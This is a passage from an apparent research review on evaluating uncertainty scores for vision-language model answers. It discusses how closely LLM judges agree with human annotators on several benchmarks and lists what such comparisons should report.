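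When a system samples its answer, whether that answer is correct depends partly on chance, which limits even an ideal measure of difficulty. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions in a test and a 50% chance on the rest, a score that perfectly identified the harder half would have an AUROC of only 0.74. Chance plays a smaller part at near-zero temperature, but the answer can still differ from the most common one among samples drawn at temperature 1.

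### How well judges agree with people

Recent benchmarks of visual tasks report that language-model judges agree closely with people. In *Diagram-MMU* (2026), three graduate students marked answers about scientific diagrams as correct, incorrect or unattempted. They could see the diagram but not the judge's verdict. The judge matched their majority vote 97.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94, compared with 0.92 among the students. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

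Kappa can be misleading when nearly all answers have the same label. On one group of 130 answers from the same benchmark, the judge disagreed with people only once, yet kappa was close to zero. So few answers had the rarer label that the check is a weak test of how well the judge recognises it.

*MemEye* (2026), a benchmark of visual memory, found 97.2% agreement between a GPT-5.2 judge and one person on 71 answers. Both disagreements were on the same question about a route. The reference answer described the route by its visual attributes, while the model's answer used landmarks, so the two answers could differ in content even if both fitted the images.

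In other checks, people reviewed the judge's decisions instead of marking the answers independently, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) had two people review 300 decisions on answers to questions about videos. Both reviewers rejected the same decision in only three cases, although individual reviewers disagreed with the judge 4.2% of the time. For *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four people rated a judge's decisions on 250 answers. Most discrepancies came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency.

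High agreement of this kind mainly shows that a judge can compare an answer with a reference. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to rely only on the texts, not their own knowledge, which is the right way to test that skill. This method cannot reveal a wrong reference or an invented detail that the reference does not mention. To catch those errors, annotators need to see the image and be free to overrule the reference.

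Judges appear less reliable at grouping sampled answers, which semantic entropy depends on. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts rated the consistency of 100 lists of five VLM answers. The judge's rating matched theirs exactly for 66% of the lists and was within one point for 91%. Grouping mistakes change the uncertainty score but not the correctness label, so they lower the method's real performance as well as its measured performance.

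### What a comparison should report

Researchers who compare uncertainty scores on free-form visual answers can deal with most of these problems without new methods. They should report:

- The judge's model and prompt, whether it had the image, and which answer each label belongs to.
- A check by people who can see the image, with separate error rates for answers labelled right and wrong. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human annotators.
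- The AUROC under several judges and prompts, along with the average. Ielanskyi and colleagues found little benefit beyond about ten judge runs.
- The AUROC of answer length alone, and how much each uncertainty score adds to it.
- Results with refusals counted as errors and with refusals left out.
- A manual review of the answers labelled wrong that have the lowest uncertainty. Wrong references are likely to collect there, and a few of them can sharply reduce coverage at a strict risk limit.
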